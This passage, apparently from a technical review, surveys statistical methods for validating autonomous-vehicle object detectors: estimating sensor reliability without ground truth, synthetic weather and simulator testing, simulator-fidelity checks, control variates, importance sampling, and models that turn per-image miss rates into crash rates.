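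The full method allows for false alarms. It treats whether an object is present in a given area at each moment as unknown. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports, from all three detecting an object to none detecting one. A Bayesian calculation then estimates the detection and false-alarm probabilities that best explain how often each pattern occurs.

With three sensors there are seven unknowns: a detection probability and a false-alarm probability for each sensor, and the share of moments with an object present. The eight pattern frequencies add up to 1, so only seven are independent. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven, so the tester has to assume whether the sensors tend to fail together. Five sensors have 31 independent frequencies and 11 basic unknowns, which leaves 20 frequencies for estimating joint failures.

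Assuming that the sensors fail independently can greatly understate their miss rates. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 trucks are invisible to all three sensors, perhaps because of dense spray, and that each sensor detects 99.9% of the rest. The three sensors agree almost perfectly, so a calculation that assumes independence puts each sensor's miss rate at 0.1%, when the true rate is 1.1%. The trucks that all three sensors miss go uncounted, as does a truck that both annotator and detector miss.

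Evidence from real sensors is mixed. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) presented the statistical method in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* and tested it on simulated data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) later checked the method on real data from five sensors, with a high-resolution laser scanner and human labels as the reference. The estimates were of the right order of magnitude but did not match the reference exactly. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) came close to the sensors' reliabilities on data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, but the estimates changed with the calculation's settings. A method of this accuracy can help a manufacturer notice that sensors perform much worse in one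 region than elsewhere, but it is too coarse to show that a rate lies just below a limit.

#### Test hours for one sensor and for three

In their 2017 paper on test design, Berk and colleagues calculate how much driving such a demonstration would take. They set a target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant errors per hour for a single sensor and require a 95% probability that the sensor meets it. Under a standard assumption of ignorance about the rate, the sensor would need 19.2 million hours without an error. The zero-failure bound would require 30 million hours. If one error occurred in 19.2 million hours, they could claim only a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

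They then divide the hours by weather. In a region with 65% sunshine, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow, the test needs 12.48 million hours in sunshine, 2.88 million each in rain and cloud, and 0.96 million in snow.

Using three sensors of the same kind with a majority vote can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the reduction depends on how correlated their errors are. The system fails only if at least two sensors make an error at the same time. If their errors are independent, each sensor may make one error every 20 hours, which a 40-hour test can demonstrate. A correlation of 0.0001, meaning that about one in 10,000 of a sensor's errors coincides with another's, raises the required test from 40 to 5,900 hours. With complete dependence, the test again takes 19.2 million hours.

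The saving therefore depends on showing that the correlation is tiny, which Berk and colleagues expect to require more driving. Counting joint errors directly would save nothing. Under a majority vote, a joint error of two sensors is itself a system failure, and showing by observation that such failures are rarer than 10⁻⁷ per hour takes the same tens of millions of hours of driving. The 2018 paper argues that radar, camera and laser scanner should be only weakly dependent because they work on different physical principles, but concedes that a camera at night or a dirty laser scanner can leave the car with fewer working sensors than the calculation assumes.

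## What synthetic data add

Only two of Hüger's thousand recorded frames were taken at night. A team that wants 3,000 approaches to a bus standing sideways in fog will not get them by driving, but it can generate them on a computer.

Synthetic test images can come from a driving simulator such as CARLA, which uses three-dimensional models of roads, vehicles and people to render the images a camera would take. They can also be made from real recordings. An editing program can add fog, rain or darkness, or a neural network can reconstruct the recorded street in three dimensions so that the car can follow a slightly different path through it. A third source is an image generator, which creates a new image from a description, as in the traffic-rule tests by Mozumder and colleagues. Some simulations produce no images and instead sample the detector's errors from a statistical model of the detector,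 called a perception error model.

Synthetic data can fill any partition that someone can describe. They also let a tester change one condition and keep the rest fixed, which is rarely possible on a real road because the light and traffic also change when fog comes down. Simulators record the position of every truck they place, so their labels include even dark or half-hidden ones. Edited recordings keep the original labels, including any mistakes, and generated images may not match their descriptions. Mozumder and colleagues, for example, found vehicles at the wrong distance.

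### A braking system that exists only in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used simulated data for every stage of a safety argument, from the requirements to the final tests. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system for country roads. It runs in a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road on a clear day with the sun overhead, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

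SMIRK activates when the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If so, a second network compresses the image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so SMIRK does not brake, to avoid stopping for something that merely resembles a person. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. This prevents some phantom braking, but if the second network rejects a pedestrian in even one image, SMIRK does not brake for that pedestrian at all.

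The requirements include a miss rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres and false detections in at most 0.1% of images. Another requirement is closer to counting encounters because it applies to sequences of five consecutive images. In 99% of these sequences, the detector may miss the pedestrian at most once.

Borg and colleagues took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and had each walk or run through 616 scenarios. In 560 of these the figure crosses the road, from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56 it moves parallel to the road. To the resulting 4,928 scenarios they added 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake. They trained the detector on three of the adult figures and kept three others, including the child and the road worker, for the final test. Pictures of the same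 figure look much alike, so separating the figures serves the same purpose as keeping a recorded sequence in one part of the data.

To test the complete system, they divided each scenario property into levels, which gave 2,430 combinations with a pedestrian. They chose 25 of these and report that the 25 cover every pair of levels. But 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions already form 30 pairs. In the published list, a pedestrian walks straight towards the car in only one scenario.

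Borg and his co-authors consider the objects that are not pedestrians the weakest part of the simulated data. A car on a real country road meets signposts, bins, deer and hay bales, and a test with cubes and cones is weak evidence of how often it would brake for those. The pedestrian scenarios lie on an even grid, so a person running at 4 metres per second appears as often as one strolling at 1. A miss rate averaged over this grid therefore gives a quarter of its weight to pedestrians running at that speed, whatever their share on real roads.

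### Changing only the weather

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, presented ALONSO, a method for finding the weather in which a detector stops being good enough. Their program adds fog, low light, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground to the 7,481 labelled street images of the KITTI dataset, with each effect at nine intensities from 0 to 1, and leaves the vehicles and their labels unchanged. It estimates how far away each part of the scene is, so distant cars fade into the fog before near ones do.

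Their measure is the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false detections + missed detections).

A detector passes at a weather setting if its F1 over all the images is at least 0.65. This is lenient, because a detector with no false detections could miss about 52% of the real vehicles and still pass. Li and colleagues chose 0.65 because it was the highest round value that all three of their detectors reached in clear weather.

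Three kinds of weather at nine intensities each make 729 combinations, and each one means running the detector on thousands of edited images. ALONSO tests only some of them:

1. It measures F1 at 11 starting settings, including the mildest and most severe combinations.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts F1 at the untested settings from the scores at nearby ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
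3. It works out which further measurement should most reduce the doubt, over the whole grid, about which settings pass. It makes that measurement and fits the model again.
4. It stops once the model has been unsure about no more than a tenth of the grid after three updates in a row.

On average, ALONSO stopped after 69 of the 729 settings. Li and colleagues had also measured the full grid, so they could check its results. In 188 of 190 runs, ALONSO wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, Faster R-CNN failed at only six or thirteen settings on the whole grid, and ALONSO missed one of them. In further tests, the number of measurements was fixed in advance at 8, 24 or 64 for one, two or three kinds of weather. In total, ALONSO got 23 of 9,120 predictions for settings between the grid points wrong in these tests,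 compared with 132 when the same model learned from randomly chosen settings.

This matters for partitioned testing because estimating each partition separately ignores similarities between them, such as that between light fog and slightly thicker fog. When a detector's performance changes smoothly with the weather, evidence from one partition can inform the estimates for its neighbours, which Herd and colleagues said their method could not do. Smoothness is a safer assumption for fog density than for vehicle type.

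The boundary also depends heavily on the detector. In clear weather, YOLO11s had the highest F1, 0.78, against 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.70 for RT-DETR-L. With medium fog and the lowest light, it was the only one of the three to fail. Using one detector's boundary to predict another's results was wrong at 34.5% of settings, so a team that changes its detector has to measure the boundary again.

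Li and colleagues then asked whether a boundary carries over to a new image from the same drive. They used a clear image of the new scene and measurements on similar images to predict whether the detector would pass. Their predictions were correct for 77.8% of weather settings, and for 82.0% after four tests on the new image. But many of the similar images were close neighbours in the same recording. When they held out a whole stretch of each drive, copying the result of the most similar image was wrong 39% of the time instead of 24%, and was no more accurate than using the drive's average. They leave open whether the boundaries hold for natural weather on a new route.

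#### The editing tool can cause the failure

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used a simpler search. They started with 100 images, 60 of them from dashcams, and increased the strength of seven effects in steps of 2.5% until a detector's output changed. A detector's score is the average strength at which this happened. Faster R-CNN scored 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%.

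The score measures a detector's stability rather than its accuracy, because it compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear picture. A detector that missed a truck in clear weather could miss it again in fog without lowering its score. An average is also a poor safety limit. Pettersen and Zhu conclude from Faster R-CNN's fog score of 0.70 that the detector is dangerous to rely on above 70% fog. If the individual pictures are spread evenly around that average, the detector had already failed on about half of them below 70% fog.

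Pettersen and Zhu's confidence data also show how a tool can distort test results. All four detectors lost confidence abruptly at rain strengths of about 40% and 60%. When snow strength rose from 0 to 2.5%, the confidence of all four collapsed, then recovered as the snow became heavier. Real snowfall would be unlikely to cause this pattern, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the editing program.

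The two weather studies rank the same two detectors in opposite order. Faster R-CNN is far more robust than YOLOv11s in Pettersen and Zhu's test, but in Li and colleagues' tests YOLO11s passes at 3,007 of 4,201 weather settings and Faster R-CNN at 2,266. The studies used different images, editing programs and pass criteria, and their results do not show which of these differences caused the reversal. An engineer who relied on either study alone to choose a detector would be overconfident.

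Generated images can also be used to search in the same way over objects instead of weather. SCROD, a 2023 method that Li and colleagues cite, controls the content of the generated images to expose errors that a detector makes with particular arrangements of objects.

### A stop sign in CARLA and on a real road

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ties the pass criterion to braking. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h and needs 25.55 metres to stop. Five detectors (two YOLO versions and three from the DETR family) look for the sign. Their average confidence must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign, and then stay at or above 0.75.

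The first experiment covered 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of occlusion. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, such as bushes, graffiti and altered signs. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun impaired detection most, and anything in front of the sign delayed its detection. With a parked ambulance partly covering the sign on a clear day, the average confidence was practically zero at 25.55 metres and reached the threshold of 0.75 only about 13.5 metres from the sign. On a rainy night, it rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and passed the threshold at about 12.5 metres.

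The criterion is too lenient for the wet scenarios because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance throughout, although their own formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt. The average of five detectors also measures something different from the output of the one detector a car would carry.

They then drove a real car towards a real stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 16 km/h, the detector's confidence was high from 28 metres, dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 40 km/h, it stayed at zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. Late detection and sudden loss of confidence had both occurred in the simulator, which makes it useful for finding out what can go wrong. Two runs are too few to establish whether these failures happen as often on the road as in CARLA,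 and Vassilev and his co-authors call the comparison qualitative. They also caution that CARLA's pictures are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera stays sharp at speeds where a real one would blur.

### The rate of a different experiment

Suppose a simulator shows the braking car 10,000 trucks in fog and the detector misses 100 of them. That 1% is the miss rate for the trucks and fog the team put into the simulator. It can differ from the rate on the road for two reasons.

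Whoever sets up a simulation chooses how often each situation occurs in it. Exposure weights can correct for this if the simulator's settings correspond to quantities that people measure in the real world. Pettersen and Zhu point out that a fog strength of 70% has to be converted into a visibility in metres before it is meaningful. ALONSO's fog is easier to convert. At intensity s, the share of light that arrives from an object d metres away is e^(−0.06sd). Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which this share falls to 5%, so the thickest fog in the experiment (s = 1) has a visibility of 50 metres and the medium setting 100 metres. Weather stations record how often visibility falls to these levels.

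The other reason is that a simulated truck in fog produces different pixels from a real one. A weight cannot correct for that because the error is in the failure probability, and it could go in either direction. Clean, sharp images may be easier for a detector than those from a dirty lens on a bumpy road, but a detector trained on photographs may perform worse on rendered images. SMIRK's detector avoided the second problem because Borg and colleagues trained it in the same simulator they used to test it.

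### Is the simulator close enough?

Only a comparison of simulated and real results can show how large the gap is in a particular case. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines when a simulator is good enough for estimating a failure rate. The simulator has "risk estimation fidelity" if its estimate differs from the estimate from real scenarios by less than a tolerance ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − α.

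They split the difference between the two estimates into three parts: the sampling error of the simulated test, the sampling error of the real test, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road. More testing shrinks both sampling errors. Only a better simulator shrinks the bias. Their procedure follows from this:

1. Run a limited number of real scenarios, sampled according to the operational profile, and estimate the failure rate.
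2. Run comparable scenarios in the simulator and estimate the rate there.
3. Check whether the two estimates agree within the tolerance at the required confidence.
4. If they do not, run more simulated scenarios until they do or until more runs stop helping.
5. If they still disagree, improve the simulator and return to step 2.
6. If that fails too, find the smallest tolerance at which the simulator would pass.
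7. Run the large simulated test.
8. Repeat the check as real data come in after the vehicle is on the road.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the steps with invented numbers, counting near-misses as failures. They assume 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator's rate must be within 2 percentage points of the real rate with 95% confidence. The estimates differ by 1.15 points, and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.88 points, mostly because the real sample is small. The probability that the difference is within the tolerance is 0.83, below the required 0.95, so the simulator fails.

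Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near-misses in total, raises the probability to 0.91. Most of this rise comes from the larger share of near-misses in the new runs. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have risen only to 0.84. After an improvement to the simulator, 2,000 runs produce 58 near-misses, a rate of 2.9%, and the simulator just passes. A final test with 50,000 simulated scenarios and 1,415 near-misses puts the simulated rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

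That interval is narrow, but it describes the simulator. The check allows the rate on the road to differ by 2 percentage points, so the real rate could be as high as about 5.0%. The same method applied to the 500 real scenarios alone also gives an upper limit of 5.0%, so in this example the 50,000 simulated scenarios add practically nothing to what the team can claim about the road.

When failures are rare, the check becomes too easy to pass. If a car fails in one real scenario in 10,000, a sample of 500 will contain no failures 95% of the time, and a simulator that never produces a failure would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues make this point and consider a failed check more informative than a passed one. They propose combining the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its makers developed it, in a Bayesian calculation that they leave to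 future work. They also note that the simulated and real cars can fail at the same rate but in different ways. For example, the simulated car may miss white trailers while the real one misses timber lorries.

### Correcting the real estimate with simulated results

A team can use simulation without trusting the failure rate it produces. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the estimate from real tests and uses the simulator only to judge whether those tests happened to be easier or harder than usual. Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate.

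An invented example shows the principle. A car makes 100 real approaches to trucks in fog and fails in 4. The team rebuilds the same 100 approaches in a simulator, where the car fails in 6. It also simulates 10,000 other foggy approaches from ordinary driving, and there the car fails in 3%. By the simulator's standards, the 100 real approaches were unusually hard, so the true rate is probably below 4%. The formula is

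estimate = F − β × (G₁ − G₂),

where F is the average real result, G₁ the average simulated result for the same encounters, G₂ the average for the additional simulated ones, and β a factor that the team calculates from the pairs. If β is 0.5, the estimate is 4% − 0.5 × (6% − 3%) = 2.5%. A simulator that makes every approach twice as dangerous does no harm here, because G₁ and G₂ contain the same exaggeration. The method does require that the real and the simulated encounters come from the same mix of conditions.

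How much it helps depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results of the same encounters. With n pairs, k additional simulated encounters and the best choice of β, the variance is

variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F),

where Var(F) is the variance of a single real result. The fraction k/(k + n) approaches 1 as the team adds simulations, so however many it runs, the variance cannot fall below 1 − ρ² times the original.

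Luo and colleagues work at the chip company NVIDIA, and tested the method on real drives with a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. For driving through intersections they had 138 real episodes, each with a simulated counterpart, and 781 additional simulated ones. They estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle. The correlation was 0.995, the variance fell by 82.9%, and the 138 real episodes did the work of 807. Putting other correlations into the formula, with the same numbers of episodes, shows how quickly the benefit shrinks:

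| Correlation | Real episodes that 138 are worth | With unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 870 | 13,800 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 726 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 184 |
| 0.07 | 139 | 139 |

The formula gives 870 where the measured variances give 807. At a correlation of 0.5, the simulator adds the equivalent of 37 real episodes, and further simulation could raise that to at most 46. The last row roughly matches another of the group's experiments, in which a four-legged robot had to walk at a commanded speed. There the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. The group then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

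A correlation of 0.995 is plausible for the distance to the nearest car, since the simulator rebuilds the recorded street with the same cars in it. A correlation that high is harder to reach for missed detections. For a rare failure that is equally common on the road and in simulation, the correlation ρ is roughly the share of the real failures that also occur when the simulator replays the same encounter. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that, in simulation, the detector misses about half of the trucks it missed on the road. If the real encounters contain no failure, the correlation can't be computed, and the method sets β to zero and returns an estimate of zero with a variance of zero, as plain counting does.

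Luo and colleagues also point out that test fleets tend to record interesting situations rather than typical ones, which violates the assumption about the mix of conditions, and that an average gives little information about the worst cases. Counting the 138 episodes separately also assumes that they are independent encounters.

### Making failures common and weighting them back

Importance sampling deals with a different problem, the waste of running millions of simulations in which nothing happens. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more frequent and then counts each failure for less. If dense fog is ten times as common in the simulation as on the road, each failure in dense fog counts as a tenth of a failure. In general, each one counts with the weight

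L = probability of this input in real use / probability of this input in the test,

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of tests. This is the same principle as labelling more of the suspicious pictures and correcting for it afterwards. It works best if the tester knows where the failures are, which is rarely clear for a neural network.

In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues train a second network to find inputs that cause errors, a method called Deep Importance Sampling (Deep IS). They tested it on a classifier that identifies German traffic signs in 32-by-32-pixel pictures with 98.7% accuracy. They took a correctly recognised picture of each type of sign and added random noise to every pixel to estimate how often the noise makes the classifier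 give a wrong answer.

1. Collect noisy pictures, some of which the classifier gets wrong, and train a small network to tell the two groups apart. It provides an approximate map of the region where the classifier fails.
2. Search this region for the points that the noise is most likely to reach. A point is worth adding if the ones already found do not cover its surroundings.
3. Draw new noisy pictures around these points, where failures are frequent.
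4. Run the real classifier on the new pictures and add up the weights of its failures.

With the weaker noise, the classifier failed on about two pictures in a million. Arief and colleagues report that estimating this rate to within 10% took 18.2 million pictures with plain random sampling and 418,983 with Deep IS, about one forty-third as many. The reduction may be even larger, because 18.2 million pictures contain only about 36 failures, enough for a precision of roughly 17%, and plain sampling would need some 50 million to reach 10%. With stronger noise, the failure rate was 0.086% and Deep IS needed half as many pictures as plain sampling, so the method helps mainly when failures are rare.

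The method can also miss some failure points. Finding the first 100 took 72 hours, and the failure region has far more than 100. Failures far from all the chosen points rarely appear in the sample, so the estimate tends to be too low, without any sign of a problem. In the test with stronger noise, it was 9% below the value from plain sampling. An earlier version of the method instead calculates a mathematically guaranteed upper limit, but for the rarer failures that limit was 14 times the true rate.

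Importance sampling needs the probability of each input in real use. Arief and colleagues know it because they chose the noise themselves. Nobody can write down such a probability for photographs of trucks. A team can assign probabilities to a simulator's settings, such as fog density, distance and the height of the sun, by estimating from weather and traffic records how often each value occurs. Importance sampling then gives an efficient estimate of how often the detector would fail if the real world looked like the simulator.

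### Partitions without real data

Control variates remove the simulator's bias only where the team has real encounters to pair with simulated ones, and importance sampling does not reduce it. The rarest partitions, such as the bus standing sideways in fog, have no such pairs. Luo and colleagues trained their prediction network partly on other types of driving scene, and it still improved the correlation in the type they were estimating, but the correction came from real episodes of that type. A team could assume that its simulator's bias is the same in fog as in rain, but it would need recordings in fog to check.

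A gap between simulated and real failure rates can cause a large error in the overall estimate. In the earlier example with three kinds of weather, the detector fails in 1% of foggy encounters, and the overall rate is 3.7 failures in 10,000. Suppose the 1% came from 100,000 simulated encounters, so that its sampling error is negligible, but the true rate in fog is 3%. The overall rate is then 7.7 in 10,000, more than twice the estimate, and simulating more encounters would not correct the error.

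Ruling out a large underestimate of the failure rate in simulation takes about as much driving as measuring the rate directly. If the simulated failure rate in a partition is one in 10,000, the team needs 10,000 real encounters there without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most three times as high. The team can get some pairs of real and simulated encounters by staging runs on a track and rebuilding them in the simulator, but only for the vehicles and conditions it can stage.

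Simulated failure rates can help a team decide where to test even if the simulator is biased, because they can serve as the guesses that Neyman allocation needs. Suppose the simulator estimates the failure rate in fog at 0.25% when it is really 1%. Neyman allocation then assigns about 2,650 of the 33,300 real encounters to fog instead of the ideal 4,900. The standard deviation of the overall estimate rises from 0.74 to 0.76 in 10,000, but the estimate is still right on average because the simulated rates are used only to allocate the tests.

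## How detection errors become hazardous events

The share of images in which a detector misses a truck is a poor guide to how often the car hits one. Suppose the braking car is driving at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, and needs 30 metres to stop. Its software brakes as soon as the detector reports a truck within 40 metres, so misses at 200 metres make no difference. The car takes half a second to go from 40 to 30 metres away from the truck, and its camera takes ten images in that time. If the detector reports the truck only in the tenth image, the car still stops just in time, but if the detector misses it in all ten, the car hits the truck.

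### When one detection is enough

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, analyse a car of this kind. It drives at constant speed along a straight single-lane road on which stationary obstacles sometimes appear, and it brakes fully as soon as a single distance estimate falls below a threshold. Their starting point is

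expected collisions = expected obstacles × probability that the car hits an obstacle.

The number of obstacles comes from traffic records and the probability from tests of the detector. A team can therefore reuse the traffic records when it changes the detector, and reuse the test results in a new region if the obstacles and conditions there are similar.

The car hits an obstacle only if the detector fails in every image between the braking threshold and the last point at which braking still helps. Placing the obstacle beyond the threshold counts as a failure too. The chance of failing in all these images can't be greater than the chance of failing in any one of them, so

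probability of a hit ≤ lowest failure probability in any single image.

This is true however the errors depend on one another. The lowest probability is usually in the last image, where the obstacle is closest, but the tester doesn't have to know which image has it. An average is never below the lowest value, so images drawn at random from the whole stretch also give a valid bound. The draw must not depend on the detector's output, so the tester can't, for example, use only images in which the detector reports something nearby.

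In their example, the target is fewer than one collision in 100,000 km. The car meets the target if there is fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and the detector fails in fewer than one in 1,000 images. The error probability of this conclusion is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two claims.

Splitting the claim into one about the detector and one about obstacles saves a lot of driving. For a stricter target of one collision in a million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues require fewer than one obstacle per 1,000 km and fewer than one failure in 1,000 images. If the true values are half of these limits, 15,922 test images give an 80% chance of proving the detector claim, and about 26,500 km of observed road give the same chance of proving the obstacle claim. If the two sets of data are independent, the chance of proving both is about 64%. The total probability of wrongly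 accepting the claims is at most 10%. Proving the collision rate directly would take 2.3 million km of driving without a collision. The 15,922 images have to show different obstacles, but the team can stage them.

The model leaves out the effects of false detections. In it, the car drives on after each one, so a detector that reported an obstacle in every image would count as perfectly safe. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that a fuller analysis would also have to bound how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

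### Ten misses in a row

The bound is pessimistic if the errors are independent. Suppose the detector misses the truck in 1% of images, and the car has ten images in which to react. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the truck in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the detector either misses the truck in all ten images or detects it in all ten, the probability of missing it in all ten is 10⁻². The collision rates differ by a factor of 10¹⁸, although the measured miss rate is the same in both cases.

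Real detectors lie somewhere in between. In a simple model, the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the truck in the previous image:

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% | 10⁻² |

Even this model can be too optimistic, because it treats all trucks alike. Suppose the detector never recognises one truck in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual load, and misses the others in 0.9% of images, independently from image to image. The overall miss rate is still 1%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the unrecognisable trucks. Training that halved the miss rate for the other trucks would barely change the collision rate.

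Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst dependence when they want to prove that a car is safe, and independence when they want to prove that it is not. If a car would hit too many obstacles with independent errors, it would hit at least as many with positively dependent ones. With ten images and a 1% miss rate, independence predicts too few collisions to reject the car. With two images and a 10% miss rate, the car would hit at least one obstacle in 100, which may be enough to reject it.

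Counting whole encounters avoids the question because a run of ten misses counts as one failure. However, each truck then provides only one data point instead of ten.

### From misses to a crash rate

Most cars have a tracker between the detector and the brakes, which remembers objects for a while after the detector stops reporting them. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, include one in the worked example for their safety-case template. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They noticed that existing safety cases make claims about crashes per million miles and about the percentage of images a detector gets right, with nothing to connect the two. Their template connects them as follows:

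1. List the driving situations in which a perception error could lead to a crash, such as approaching a stopped car, and reserve a share of the permitted risk for situations that the list omits.
2. Work out, from physics and simulation, which sequences of errors are long enough to cause a crash in each situation.
3. Multiply three probabilities: that the situation occurs, that such a sequence occurs in it, and that the sequence ends in a crash.
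4. Calculate the probability of the sequence separately for non-overlapping perception conditions, such as rain or a crowded scene, and combine the results in a weighted sum.
5. Express each of these probabilities in terms of the miss rate in single images, which testers can measure.

Only the miss rates change when the developers retrain the detector. They can also use the template in reverse, starting from an acceptable crash rate and dividing it among the situations.

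The worked example is a car approaching a stopped one at up to 40 km/h. Its detector, PointPillars, processes ten laser scans a second, and its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, the car starts to accelerate 19.65 metres from the stopped car, where losing 0.48 seconds of braking is enough to cause a crash. That loss spans five scans, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 scans.

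Salay and colleagues separate crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 uncrowded scans and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. With a 99% margin for sampling error, these rates become 6.7% and 11.0%. Assuming independent misses, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 scans:

| Scene | Upper limit on its share | Miss rate with margin | Probability of 14 or more misses |
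|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 97.3% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 4.3% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The weighted sum is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, or one possible crash in 10,000 approaches. Almost 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better there. With only 67 scans, the margin of error is large, and the binomial formula magnifies it. If a larger sample lowered the crowded figure to 6.7%, the total would fall to about an eighth of its current value.

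The published result is an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash per tenth of a second, or about one crash in 126 hours of driving, for this situation alone. The bound is this high partly because Salay and colleagues make several cautious assumptions. They assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart, and they count any 14 misses as a crash, although two separate runs of nine would do no harm.

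Independence between misses is the one assumption that can make the estimated crash rate too low. Without it, a miss rate of 6.7% still gives an expected 3.7 misses in 55 scans, but 14 or more misses can occur in up to 3.7/14, or 26%, of approaches. Salay and colleagues say that independence suits typical cars, but that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They propose a separate formula for such cars. If one car in 1,000 were of this kind, the probability of a crash per approach would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and the bound would become one crash in about 11 hours.

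### Simulating the errors instead of the images

As driving software grows, it becomes harder to work out by hand which sequences of missed detections cause a crash. A simulator can find these sequences, and it needs no images if it uses a perception error model. The model takes a description of the scene, such as the type and distance of the vehicle ahead, and randomly determines whether the detector reports that vehicle, using a probability measured on real recordings.

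Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, built an error model for a YOLO detector trained on KITTI. They recorded whether the detector found each of 37,498 labelled objects, then trained a small network to predict this from the object's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. They then used the network in a CARLA simulation where one car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The car in front stops abruptly, and the follower brakes if the error model reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

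In 10,000 ordinary simulations there was no crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore used a version of importance sampling that learns where to add the misses:

1. Run 100 simulations and rank them by how close the cars came.
2. Adjust a second network, which sets the chance of detection at each distance, so that the most dangerous runs become more likely.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Run 100 final simulations with the adjusted chances and add up the weights of the crashes.

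The second network learned to leave detection almost unchanged at safe distances and to reduce it only where a miss matters. Of the final 100 runs, 52 ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Plain sampling would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ runs to produce one crash, whereas the adaptive method used about 1,200 in total. A cruder scheme that detected the car half the time at every distance produced 77 crashes in 100 runs but an estimate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, because nearly all its crashes contained far more misses than necessary. Plain sampling would need too many runs to check any of these estimates.

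The efficiency gain is real, but the crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ depends on the error model. The model draws a new random result at every time step, so given the distance and the other inputs, a miss at one step does not make a miss at the next more likely. If the real detector always missed one vehicle in a million, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times higher.

Such blind spots are plausible here. The error model separated detected from missed objects only moderately well (AUROC 0.777), so its inputs leave out much of what makes an object hard to detect. Innes and Ramamoorthy name weather, time of day and reflections from the road as such factors, and these last longer than one image. An error model could allow for them by drawing a hidden "difficulty" once per encounter and using it for every image, but fitting it would require recordings of whole encounters.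 The existing model also produces no false detections, because it was trained only on labelled objects.

### How often the traffic is dangerous

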